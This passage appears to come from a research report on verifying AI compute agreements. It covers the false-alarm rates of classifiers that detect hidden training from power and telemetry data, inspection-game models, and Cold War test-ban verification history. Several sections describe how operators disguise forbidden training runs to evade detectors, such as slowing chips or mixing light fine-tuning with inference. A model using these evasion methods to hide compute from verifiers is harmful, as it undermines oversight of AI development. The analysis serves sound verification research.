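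Some classifiers do not provide a usable scale. On Kimpson's monitor, hidden training, open training and undeclared work unrelated to AI all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so a higher score did not indicate that training was more likely. The conventional classifier in the same study gave 98.8 percent of declared windows a score of zero. Its threshold was therefore zero, so a single vote for training among 500 decision trees could trigger a flag. In either case, the verifier would have to estimate a single likelihood ratio for all flagged windows, rather than one for each score.

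### One threshold for a question, another for an inspection

C_false differs for each thing a verifier might do. Suppose that asking the operator a question about a lawful job does a thousandth as much harm as missing a forbidden run, that rerunning the job does a fiftieth as much, and that inspecting the site does a third as much. These ratios are invented, but the order is hard to dispute. The rule then gives a separate threshold for each step:

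| Step | C_false as a share of C_miss | *L* needed if 1 job in 1,000 is forbidden | *L* needed if 1 in 10,000 is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator | 1/1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Rerun the job | 1/50 | 20 | 200 |
| Inspect the site | 1/3 | 333 | 3,333 |

A flag with a likelihood ratio of 32 is enough to justify a question or a rerun at the higher base rate, but only a question at the lower one. It is not enough to justify an inspection at either rate.

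The table assumes that each step would expose any forbidden run, but a cheater might answer a question with a convincing lie. If a question exposed only one cheater in ten, the benefit of asking would be a tenth as large and the required likelihood ratio would be ten times as high. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the flag would still be strong enough to justify asking.

Volume is a more serious problem for a low threshold, because the rule treats each job as if it were the only one. A single question may be harmless, but nine million a day would overwhelm the verifier and frustrate the operators. C_false has to include the staff time taken from other cases, so it rises with the number of flags. This is another reason to combine windows first, since a hundred questions a month across 20,000 jobs would be manageable.

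Combining windows also makes waiting less harmful. If the verifier ignores one flagged window of a month-long run, it loses 30 seconds and will have thousands more chances to act. C_miss is therefore small for a single window and grows as the run nears completion. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for the same problem in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring all of them makes the detector useless. For a training run, waiting makes sense only while new evidence is arriving. Once persistent flags have raised the likelihood ratio to its maximum of about 200, further delay just gives the run more time to finish.

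### What a second test can add

To exceed that maximum, the verifier needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose it has a second test with a likelihood ratio of 100, for instance one that catches 95 percent of forbidden training and wrongly flags 0.95 percent of lawful work. If the test's errors are independent of the classifier's, the two ratios multiply to about 3,230. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability of forbidden training rises from 3 percent after the classifier's flag to 76 percent after both tests. In the daily count, the second test would leave 271,000 of the 285,000 correct flags and 84,000 of the 8.8 million false ones.

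The same test would clear all but about one of the 100 persistent cases a month. In a month with one forbidden run, the verifier would be left with two cases, one of them false. Inspecting every case that failed both tests would produce about 11 wrongful inspections a year. Under the invented costs above, that would be acceptable, since each remaining case has about a 50 percent chance of being genuine and the threshold for inspecting is 25 percent.

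This calculation assumes that the two tests make errors independently. Suppose instead that the second test looks for another feature of the same power trace and wrongly flags half of the lawful jobs that the classifier wrongly flags. Its likelihood ratio among flagged jobs is then 95 divided by 50, or 1.9, so a second positive result raises the probability that a flagged job is unlawful from 3 percent to only 6 percent. Trying the second test on lawful jobs in general would not reveal this problem.

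Gargiulo and Kulp added a second rule to their classifier to catch training that it had missed. The rule searched the same current recording for the brief dip in power during a weight update. It could change a verdict only from "inference" to "training", so it could not clear a lawful job that had been wrongly flagged. They set the rule so that it added no false alarms on the recordings they used for calibration, but it did add some when they calibrated it on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

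A more promising check to pair with a classifier would measure how much work the chips did, whatever kind it was. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines this approach. The operator declares the work, and the verifier checks whether it accounts for the energy used. Hidden work can only add to the energy used, but the energy each operation takes varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the operator can save energy on declared work and use it for undeclared work.

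Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a verifier could not rule out from a power reading. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format. The figure fell to 0.059 when the verifier could rerun the declared work under the conditions it had observed and the operator faced other restrictions.

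A lawful simulation that looks like training could pass this check, because its own declared operations would explain the energy. The check's errors should therefore be largely independent of the classifier's. However, the check is coarse. If the figure of 0.059 also held for H100s, a site with 10,000 of them could hide the work of 590, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in 20 days. The method also assumes that the declared work ran, which the verifier would have to establish by other means. Nobody has shown that such a check reaches a likelihood ratio of 100.

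### Fixing the false-alarm rate in advance

Governments may never agree on π or on the two costs. The usual alternative, named after the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, requires none of these three values. The parties choose an acceptable false-alarm rate before testing, and engineers then look for the test that detects the most cheating at that rate. The best possible test is still to act when *L* exceeds a constant, but the chosen false-alarm rate now determines that constant.

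The approach suits diplomacy in some ways. A state can check the promised rate on its own lawful work without admitting how likely it thinks its rival is to cheat, and every state is subject to the same number. The IAEA works this way when it compares a nuclear plant's books with measurements of the material there, which seldom match exactly because of measurement errors. According to the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), it sets the false-alarm probability beforehand, generally at a small value such as 1 percent, to limit how many false anomalies it must investigate. It tries to resolve a discrepancy before treating it as a possible anomaly, and it must consult the state before any special inspection. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that when advisers proposed numerical goals in 1977, including one for false alarms, the agency accepted them as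 provisional guidelines, not requirements.

The number of false alarms produced by a 1% false alarm rate depends on what is tested. An agency that tested 500 honest plants once a year would expect five false alarms a year. The same rate would produce 2.9 million a day if applied to every 30-second window on 100,000 chips, and 200 a month if applied to 20,000 jobs a month. An agreement that specified a rate would therefore do little to limit false alarms unless it also specified the unit being tested.

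A fixed false-alarm rate also doesn't determine how likely a flag is to be genuine, because that depends on how common forbidden jobs are. If the rate is 1 percent and the test catches every forbidden job, a flag has a 9 percent chance of being genuine when one job in 1,000 is forbidden, and a 50 percent chance when one in 100 is.

The actual false alarm rate may also differ from the one engineers choose, because the chosen rate holds only for work that resembles the calibration recordings. Kimpson aimed to flag 5 percent of declared windows, but on the test day the monitor flagged only 0.6 percent of text generation and 0.1 percent of idle time, because the idle recording used to set the threshold happened to be unusual. The rate can also be higher than intended. In a smaller check, a monitor using a reference from four minutes of one run flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other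 days.

### The inputs nobody has measured

The most important missing number is the false-alarm rate on a real fleet, particularly the share of lawful jobs that a classifier flags from start to finish. Existing tests are too small to measure it. If a test of *n* lawful jobs produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Even zero false alarms on all 537 of Rahman and Tajdari's lawful runs would be compatible with a rate of 0.56 percent, or 112 false cases a month in the example. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need to test about 30,000 varied lawful jobs without a false alarm.

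Continuous monitoring has been tested for even less time. Kimpson's monitor raised no alarms in 28 minutes of lawful text generation on one chip. The 95 percent upper bound on its false alarm rate is therefore 6.3 an hour per chip, or 15 million a day across 100,000 chips. Researchers also have not published how errors correlate across days, chips or sites, or the likelihood ratio of any second test on jobs that a classifier has already misclassified.

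A trial on chips whose owners have nothing to hide could supply most of these figures, but not the base rate. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that judging a detector by its costs may require an estimate of how common unknown attacks are, and secret training poses the same difficulty. The agreement itself also affects the base rate, because if monitoring deters cheating, forbidden runs become rarer and a larger share of the remaining flags is false.

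The harms are uncertain too, since they depend on how dangerous a missed model would be and on how states react to a wrong accusation. But the parties don't need an exact value for each input, because the rule uses them only in combination. If a job fails both tests, giving a combined likelihood ratio of 3,230, and an inspection does a third as much harm as a missed run, inspecting is worthwhile when more than about 1 job in 9,700 is forbidden. Two governments that can't agree on an exact base rate might still agree on whether it is above 1 in 9,700.

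## What resistance to an evader costs in false alarms

Most of the false-alarm rates above are for operators who hide nothing. An evader changes a forbidden training run until its measurements resemble those of a lawful job. To catch the disguised run, the verifier has to flag readings that lawful jobs also produce. Researchers have published many detection rates for disguised training, but few of the corresponding false-alarm rates.

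### How a disguise moves the boundary

A classifier sorts all possible readings into a flagged region and an unflagged one. When nobody hides, training and chatbots produce quite different readings, so engineers can place the boundary almost anywhere between them and make few errors. An evader accepts a slower run to move its readings across the boundary. Engineers can harden the classifier by recording the disguised run, labeling it as training and refitting the software. This moves the boundary closer to the chatbot readings, so the classifier may flag some chatbots as training.

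There is a mathematical limit on how well any classifier can do here. Let *d* be the total variation distance between a disguised run and the lawful job it imitates, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two jobs assign to any set of readings. It is 0 if the jobs produce identical readings and 1 if their readings never overlap. The flagged region is itself a set of readings, so for this pair of jobs every classifier obeys

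detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ *d*.

If a disguise reduces *d* to 0.1, a verifier who flags 90 percent of the disguised runs must also flag at least 80 percent of the lawful jobs they imitate. If 400 of the 20,000 monthly jobs in the earlier fleet example are of that kind, they alone will produce at least 320 false alarms a month. A better algorithm can't avoid this if it uses the same readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes the extreme case, in which two loads produce traces with the same distribution and any detector flags both equally often.

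The verifier can increase *d* by watching for longer or by measuring something the disguise doesn't affect. Hardening the classifier with this new information adds few false alarms, whereas only moving the boundary adds many.

### Five rounds against the telemetry classifier

Rahman and Tajdari played both sides for five rounds. In each round they designed disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then hardened it with recordings of those disguises. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. The table shows how much disguised training each version of the classifier detected:

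| Round | Broad class of disguise | Classifier before hardening | Hardened, disguise already seen | Hardened, disguise not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combinations of these | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
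| 4, several chips | Spreading training over chips | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

A disguise stopped working once the classifier was trained on recordings of it. Against unseen disguises, detection averaged 92.2 percent over all 20 families, and 95.2 percent without the two families from round 5. Detection stayed below 90 percent for five families. The hardest to detect, at 42.6 percent, mixed a light form of fine-tuning with a lot of inference.

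The results for several chips matter most for large training runs, which cannot fit on one chip. Chips that train a model together exchange data in patterns that ordinary inference lacks, so the evader has more to hide. Rahman and Tajdari expect the detector's advantage to carry over from single servers to larger clusters.

The last column somewhat overstates the classifier's performance, because the classifier had still learned from disguises in the same round that were related to the one held out. A verifier who meets an entirely new class of disguise would get results closer to those in the "before hardening" column, where detection sometimes fell to 6 percent.

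Rahman and Tajdari do not give a false-alarm rate for any round. Every disguised run in the table is training, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 percent in every round. The only false-alarm rate they report, 3.06 percent, comes from a single pooled test, so readers can't tell from it whether five rounds of hardening made the classifier flag more lawful work. To find out, they would have to test each version on the same lawful jobs, or set every version to the same false-alarm rate and compare detection rates.

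Some of the hardening probably added few false alarms, because it gave the classifier new information. After round 3 the researchers added the total energy used and the relationship between power and memory use, and after round 5 they added measures of how memory fills up at the start of a job. They also recorded more lawful inference with models of matching size, which should help keep false alarms down, but they don't report by how much.

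A second sensor might help too. A test on a desktop computer compared the chip's own power readings with those of a meter at the wall socket over 49 runs. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts. Under four families of disguise, it drew 180 to 230 watts because the disguises kept the main processor busy. A wall meter could reveal such a disguise without changing the classifier's boundary. But a lawful job that prepares a lot of data on the main processor might also draw the extra power.

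### The power probe and its extra rule

Gargiulo and Kulp report the increase in false alarms from one step of hardening. They made 1,610 five-second recordings with their current probe, 930 of undisguised work and 680 of disguised training. The disguised set has ten recordings for each combination of four disguise classes and 17 language model families.

They tested three versions of their classifier. One had learned only from undisguised work. Another had also learned from three of the disguises and faced the fourth. The last had learned from all four disguises but faced unfamiliar models. The detection rates are 95 percent intervals across the model families:

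| Training to be detected | Undisguised work only | Disguise not seen | Model not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Splitting up the weight update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the chip | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Mixing light training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| The same, with the extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
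| False alarms added by the extra rule | +0.6 points | +2.5 points | +1.4 points |

In the hardest class, the weight update takes up so little of the recording that it barely changes the classifier's summary figures. The extra rule described earlier looks for the update's dip in power. It raised detection of a disguise the classifier had not been trained on from 48–88 percent to at least 98 percent.

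By design, the rule added no false alarms on the recordings used to calibrate it. The last row shows how many percentage points it added to the false-alarm rate on recordings not used for calibration.

The 2.5 points apply to an unfamiliar disguise, the case a verifier should plan for. They correspond to ten or eleven of the 420 lawful recordings. Since each lawful workload appears in ten recordings, nearly all the extra false alarms could come from a single workload that the rule always misclassifies. In that case, no persistence rule would remove them.

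The rule raised detection of this kind of disguised training by 10 to 50 points and false alarms by 2.5 points, so a flag raised only by the rule is roughly 4 to 20 times as likely on such training as on lawful work. Under the invented costs used earlier and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that ratio justifies asking the operator a question, and at best a rerun. Once the classifier has been trained on examples of the disguise, the rule adds at most 14 points of detection while raising false alarms by 1.4 points, and for some models it adds nothing.

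Gargiulo and Kulp introduced the rule after seeing which disguise their classifier missed, so no evader had a chance to respond to it. The 98 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about an evader who knows the rule. It also isn't directly comparable with the 42.6 percent in the telemetry study, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

The disguises slowed training by 28.1 to 69.3 percent. At the upper end, the evader trains at 30.7 percent of normal speed, so the hidden run on 390 H100s described earlier would need about 1,270 chips to finish in 30 days, or 98 days on the original chips. Runs in the hardest class also train only a small number of weights, which suits an evader adapting an existing model better than one creating a new model. They would mainly threaten rules such as the lower ceiling for further training in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

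### Hiding from a detector with a fixed false-alarm rate

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* makes the comparison missing from the telemetry study, although only with simulated data. The paper set its detector to trigger on 1 percent of five-minute windows of lawful work, then tried eight classes of disguise at a total of 46 settings. Simple tests for a rhythm at one fixed frequency missed up to 88 percent of disguised windows, and one class of disguise achieved this without slowing the chips. A detector that follows the rhythm as it drifts caught at least 95 percent of windows at 43 of the 46 settings.

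Here a better algorithm made the detector harder to evade without adding false alarms, because simulated inference has no periodic cycle to track. Real data centers, however, contain lawful loads that have such cycles. A detector that can track a drifting training run can also track a lawful machine whose cycle drifts, and so could raise a false alarm that a fixed-frequency test might have avoided.

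Only one class of disguise, an extremely irregular training schedule, still hid more than a quarter of the windows. The researchers simulated 200 day-long runs of each of two versions, and combined the windows with the running-product test described earlier, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Extra compute needed for an equally good model | 267% | 93% |
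| Runs flagged within one hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs flagged within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs flagged within a day | 100% | 87% |

Neither version slowed the chips, but the model learned less from the same amount of computing. Careful tuning reduced the extra compute for version B to 81 percent. These measurements come from a small model with 30 million weights, and the extra compute could differ for a frontier model.

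Of the 26 runs of version B that escaped detection for a day, 25 would have escaped this test no matter how long it ran. In 15 of the 200 runs, the detector flagged at most 2 percent of windows, compared with 1 percent for lawful work, so a flag on one of those runs has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.

The researchers also tried the best possible algorithm under the same assumptions about how the rhythm drifts. At the same false-alarm rate, it raised detection of single windows from 45 to 61 percent for version A and from 28 to 36 percent for version B. To catch the rest with the same meter, a verifier would probably have to accept more false alarms.

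### Whether the evader knows the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari call their fifth round "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. That description is reasonable for a national regulator, which can keep its software secret from the companies it monitors.

A state that is asked to accept a rival's flags will want to examine the software first, since the verifier could otherwise tune it to single out that state's data centers. If the agreement sets a maximum false-alarm rate, the state can check it only by having the classifier run on its own lawful jobs. A state with its own copy could just as easily test whether disguised training escapes detection, without having to steal the software. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* therefore assumes an operator who knows the detector, its settings, its threshold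 and the type of meter.

This disagreement affects which telemetry result applies. In round 5, the attackers studied the classifier from round 4. A newer classifier that they had not seen had a detection rate of 43 to 87 percent, while the old one's rate was between 6 and 100 percent. The old one's rate is the relevant figure if the evader can inspect the classifier now in use. For an agreement between rival states, it is safer to assume that the evader can.

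Secrecy would also be hard to maintain. An operator who is asked about a flagged job learns that the job scored above the threshold, and a low threshold leads to many such questions. Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier and the code for their disguises, and they invite other researchers to defeat the classifier. Openness also lets outsiders measure the false-alarm rate before anyone makes an accusation.

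The two sides could publish the software but let the verifier keep its random choices secret, such as which chips it measures, when it measures them, and which flags it follows up. An evader who doesn't know when a measurement will happen has to keep up the disguise all the time, and so suffers the full slowdown.

Hardening a classifier against evaders also takes longer when one state is verifying another. Each refit changes which lawful jobs the classifier flags, so the inspected state has reason to demand a new test before accepting the update, and an evader can study the update during that test. However, a verifier who stores old recordings can run the new classifier on them, so a disguise has to withstand later versions as well as the current one. These reruns also raise new false alarms about old lawful jobs, and by then the operators may have deleted the logs needed to clear those jobs.

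### A game with a known threshold

*Inspection games in arms control* describes inspection games as mathematical models in which an inspector checks whether another party is meeting a legal obligation it may have an interest in breaking. In the invented example below, the verifier announces its threshold and its policy for following up flags, and the evader then chooses a disguise.

The fleet produces 1,000 flagged lawful jobs a month, but the verifier has time to follow up only 100. If a job is forbidden training, a follow-up always exposes it. To the evader, a successful undisguised run is worth 1, while exposure means losing the run's value and a further 4. Disguising the run slows it and reduces its value to 0.7 with a light disguise or 0.3 with a heavy one. If the run has value *v* and the chance of exposure is *e*, the evader expects to gain from cheating when (1 − *e*)*v* is greater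 than 4*e*. Deterrence therefore requires *e* to be at least *v* / (*v* + 4).

Suppose the score of an undisguised run puts it among the 100 strongest flags 99 percent of the time and among the other 900 the remaining 1 percent. A lightly disguised run is among the strongest 100 in 40 percent of cases, among the other 900 in 50 percent, and unflagged in 10 percent. For a heavy disguise, the figures are 2, 88 and 10 percent. The last three columns show the chance of exposure under three ways of using the 100 follow-ups:

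| Evader's choice | Chance needed to deter | Strongest 100 | Random 100 of all 1,000 | 30 of the strongest 100, 70 of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 20% | 99% | 10% | 30% |
| Light disguise | 14.9% | 40% | 9% | 15.9% |
| Heavy disguise | 7.0% | 2% | 9% | 7.4% |

Only the mixed policy deters all three of the evader's choices. The evader chooses the heavy disguise if the verifier always takes the strongest flags, and no disguise if the verifier picks at random from all the flags.

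Working down from the highest score was a good way to handle too many bank reports, but an evader who knows the policy only needs to score below the verifier's cutoff. A low threshold helps against disguises only if the verifier reserves some of its time for weak flags. In this example, the verifier disturbs about 100 lawful jobs a month under every policy, because staff time sets that number. However, resisting the heavy disguise lowers the chance of exposing an undisguised run from 99 to 30 percent.

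The mixed policy's margins are small and depend on knowing what the evader stands to gain and lose. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) discusses models in which the verifier is unsure of the other side's values. One earlier approach sought the greatest "excess deterrence", which here would mean following up more flags than the table requires.

If the policy deters all cheating, every follow-up disturbs a lawful job and finds nothing, so the verifier would like to stop. But if it stops, cheating becomes worthwhile again. The usual solution is an equilibrium, a probability of cheating and a probability of following up at which neither side gains by changing its behavior.

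If a 20 percent chance of exposure is just enough to deter one kind of forbidden run, a verifier whose classifier flags 40 percent of such runs has to follow up half of its flags. If the classifier flags 80 percent, the verifier has to follow up only a quarter. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, found the same paradox in a more general analysis, where states use verification technology less often as it improves.

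In equilibrium, the evader cheats just often enough to leave the verifier indifferent between acting on a flag and ignoring it. By the cost-based rule, if a wrongful inspection does a third as much harm as a missed run, this happens when 25 percent of flags are genuine. With a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, about 1.1 percent of jobs would be forbidden. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.3 percent, cheating would fall to about 0.11 percent of jobs, but 25 percent of flags would still be genuine.

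*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) uses a simple model to show that one verification system can deter violations and avoid false alarms better than another and still produce more ambiguous evidence. Suspicious evidence from a reliable system deserves more trust, but a reliable system also makes violations less likely. The share of flags that turn out to be genuine is therefore a poor measure of a classifier's value, since if a classifier deterred all cheating, every flag it raised would be a false alarm.

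Deterrence may not need a high detection rate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between two powers. In its main example, a country receives 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1.0 if the pause collapses into a race. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent, which is lower than the telemetry classifier's detection rate against the disguise it found hardest to detect. But a classifier's flag is weaker evidence than the findings in the model, which are public and always true.

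The risk of false findings makes compliance less attractive. Suppose a compliant country has a chance *f* of a false finding that ends the pause and starts the race. With the same payoffs, the detection rate needed to deter cheating becomes (0.7 + 1.5*f*) / 2.2. It rises to 39 percent if *f* is 10 percent, and to 52 percent if *f* is 30 percent. Lowering a threshold to catch more disguised training can therefore weaken deterrence if the extra false alarms lead to accusations.

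## What wrong or unprovable accusations have cost in past arms control

No state has yet accused another because of a workload classifier, so evidence on the consequences of a wrong accusation must come from older treaties. Nuclear test monitoring is the closest parallel because seismographs, like power meters, record signals that both lawful and forbidden events produce, and someone has to decide which signals justify an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite problem, because its members can demand inspections but don't.

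### The test-ban talks, 1958–1963

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, they concluded that 160 to 170 staffed stations, ten ships and on-site inspections could detect and identify explosions as small as 1 to 5 kilotons (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT). Underground tests were the hardest to identify because earthquakes also shake the ground. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* reports that even at five kilotons and above, tremors that could not be identified as earthquakes might lead to as many as 100 demands for inspection a year.

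New American underground tests soon suggested that an event had to be about twice as large as the experts had thought for stations to identify it. American scientists also calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge cavity could weaken its signal a hundredfold or more. The Soviet delegation dismissed these findings as attempts to prevent an agreement, while American opponents of a ban treated them as proof that nobody could verify one. The cavity problem was smaller than the opponents claimed. Thirty years later, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) still considered cavities potentially the most effective way to evade detection, but not a credible one above 10 kilotons.

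In January 1960 American officials discussed banning only those underground tests that would register above a certain seismic magnitude. President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, brought a table showing how many Soviet earthquakes a year would remain unidentified at each possible limit. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* preserves it:

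| Magnitude limit | Equivalent test | Soviet earthquakes above the limit | Unidentified, wider network | Unidentified, stations only in the USSR and US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 110 kilotons | 32 | 3 | 8 |
| 5.00 | 43 kilotons | 59 | 8 | 27 |
| 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 105 | 25 | 70 |
| 4.50 | 8 kilotons | 185 | 95 | 150 |
| 4.25 | 3.3 kilotons | 335 | 245 | 300 |
| 4.00 | 1.45 kilotons | 580 | 490 | 545 |

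The wider network identifies 90 earthquakes in each of the last three rows. Lowering the limit from 4.50 to 4.00 would therefore add 395 earthquakes a year, none of which the network could identify. These counts also depended on who read the seismograms. Estimates of how much a good seismologist could shorten the list ranged from 30 percent to a factor of ten.

Kistiakowsky recommended a limit of magnitude 4.75 as a compromise, because a higher limit would make it hard to justify a large monitoring system and a lower one would require a great many inspections to deter cheating. The draft instructions to the American negotiators, in the State Department's *Tabs A and B to Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals* (1960), proposed inspecting 20 percent of unidentified events above 4.75. If the two sides could not agree on how to identify an earthquake, inspectors would visit 10 percent of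 all located events. Under either rule, officials expected 10 to 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union.

They also debated whether to ask for a percentage or a fixed number. A percentage would adjust automatically in years with many earthquakes, and it would reward the Soviet Union for helping to improve the network, since fewer unexplained events would mean fewer inspectors. A fixed number would be easier to negotiate and explain to the public, and it would avoid the quarrel over identification.

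The Defense Department wanted to inspect every unidentified seismic event above magnitude 5. Keeny objected in *Memorandum for the Record by Keeny* that deterrence did not require this, because only a series of secret tests would threaten American security. If inspectors visited a random 20 percent of unexplained events, they would have an 89 percent chance of visiting at least one of ten secret tests. The argument is weaker for AI, because an evader may need only one completed training run.

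The Soviet Union wanted the two governments to set a fixed number of inspections by political decision. An agreement looked possible until May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In 1961 the United States asked for 12 to 20 inspections a year, depending on the number of unidentified events, and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 the United States had lowered its request to seven. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but according to the National Academies, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev felt politically secure enough to propose it.

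In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this episode to agreements on AI compute and observes that neither number, three or seven, came from a seismologist. Both were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The American number began as a share of unexplained events, but by March 1963 its link to those events was so weak that an American delegate quoted the Secretary of State's question, "the number of what?", and told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the two sides still had to define an inspection.

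The 1960 table suggests that a better network would have been worth more than the four inspections in dispute. Suppose the Soviet Union carried out ten secret tests a year above magnitude 4.75, and inspectors chose at random among the unexplained events. Their chance of visiting at least one test would have been:

| Inspections a year | 70 unexplained events | 25 unexplained events |
|---|---|---|
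| 3 | 35% | 72% |
| 7 | 65% | 96% |

Three inspections with the wider network would have worked better than seven with the narrower one. This comparison is only an illustration, because by 1963 the proposed ban had no magnitude limit and so covered many smaller events. The wider network also needed stations in China, which was not taking part in the talks.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of three inspections, claiming that the West would use them for spying. The treaty the two sides signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where verification would have required inspections. The Soviet Union kept testing underground until 1990. The inspection quota was the largest obstacle to a full ban, but the governments also disagreed about who would staff the monitoring stations and whether each side could veto the system's decisions.

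A compute agreement could call for many more inspections. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips described earlier produced 100 persistent false cases a month, or 1,200 a year. Inspecting 20 percent of them would mean 240 inspections a year, far more than the seven the Soviet Union refused. The verifier would therefore have to clear nearly all cases by other means first. It has one advantage over the seismologists, because the operator of a flagged job can answer questions and produce a log.

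Compute monitoring also has a problem that the nuclear test-ban negotiators didn't face. An evader can schedule as many lawful jobs that look like training as it likes, whereas no government could produce earthquakes to hide a nuclear test. These decoys would lower the chance that inspectors pick the forbidden run under a fixed quota, but under a percentage quota each one would bring the evader more inspections.

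### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Both said they were observing the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Seismic stations all over the world could easily detect explosions of this size, so the dispute was over how large the explosions were.

Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from the strength of its waves. The United States based its formula on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the formula made the same bomb look bigger there. The United States had reason to expect this, because in 1965 the formula had put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons (van der Vink and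 Paine 1993, *The Politics of Verification*).

When the limit took effect, the Air Force's monitoring center began reporting Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration later protested in private. In 1977 the center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction. But it recommended only about half the correction the data indicated, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Like lowering a classifier's threshold, this made lawful tests near the limit look illegal. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

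In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reviewed the evidence on Soviet nuclear tests. Of more than 200 tests since 1974, about ten had a best estimate above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit. All the estimates, Soviet and American, were within the range expected if no test had exceeded 150 kilotons. If a state tests exactly at the limit, about half the estimates will be above it, and the chance that the estimates for ten such tests will all be below it is about one in a thousand. Statistical studies of the Soviet tests as a whole found a pattern consistent with compliance.

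Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. They quoted it as a "factor of two", which meant that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and a cheater could not know beforehand which way the error would go. In 1988 the head of the US arms control agency treated uncertainty as evidence of guilt, testifying that "we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating the treaty" because the government could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

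Data from a few explosions of known size at the Soviet site would have corrected the formula. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification. The Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted the estimates, so the data that could have settled their doubts did not arrive until June 1988.

That year American and Soviet scientists also measured an American test together. The Reagan administration's preferred method, which used a cable buried beside the bomb, put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet seismic estimate was 140 kilotons. American officials insisted that the test was legal. If they were right, the method they preferred had produced a false alarm against the United States.

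It is harder to say what harm the accusations did. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the accusations delayed progress toward a complete test ban, but also that the Reagan and Bush administrations did not want a ban and used verification as an excuse. Their account of motives is not neutral, because Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an advocacy group that was running its own seismic project with Soviet scientists. But they quote a former Pentagon official who said that some colleagues valued the cable method because it would slow the talks. If they are right, opponents of a ban used the biased formula as an argument, and might simply have looked for another argument if the formula had been better.

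The episode is also evidence against Cankaya's warning that an agreement will quickly collapse under false positives. The two states kept observing the limit through almost a decade of public accusations, and the Soviet Union let American scientists set up seismic stations near its test site. But those accusations never led to a demand for an inspection, which would have tested Soviet patience much more.

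A workload classifier could repeat the Nevada mistake. Rahman and Tajdari tested theirs only on Nvidia chips, so their results don't show how well it would work on Chinese ones. Estimates of a run's size could also be biased. Suppose a site's software achieves 25 percent of its chips' peak speed, but the verifier assumes 40 percent. A lawful run of 7 × 10²³ operations would then look like 1.1 × 10²⁴, just above the upper limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Every run at that site would look 60 percent too large, so observing more runs would make the verifier more confident without correcting the error.

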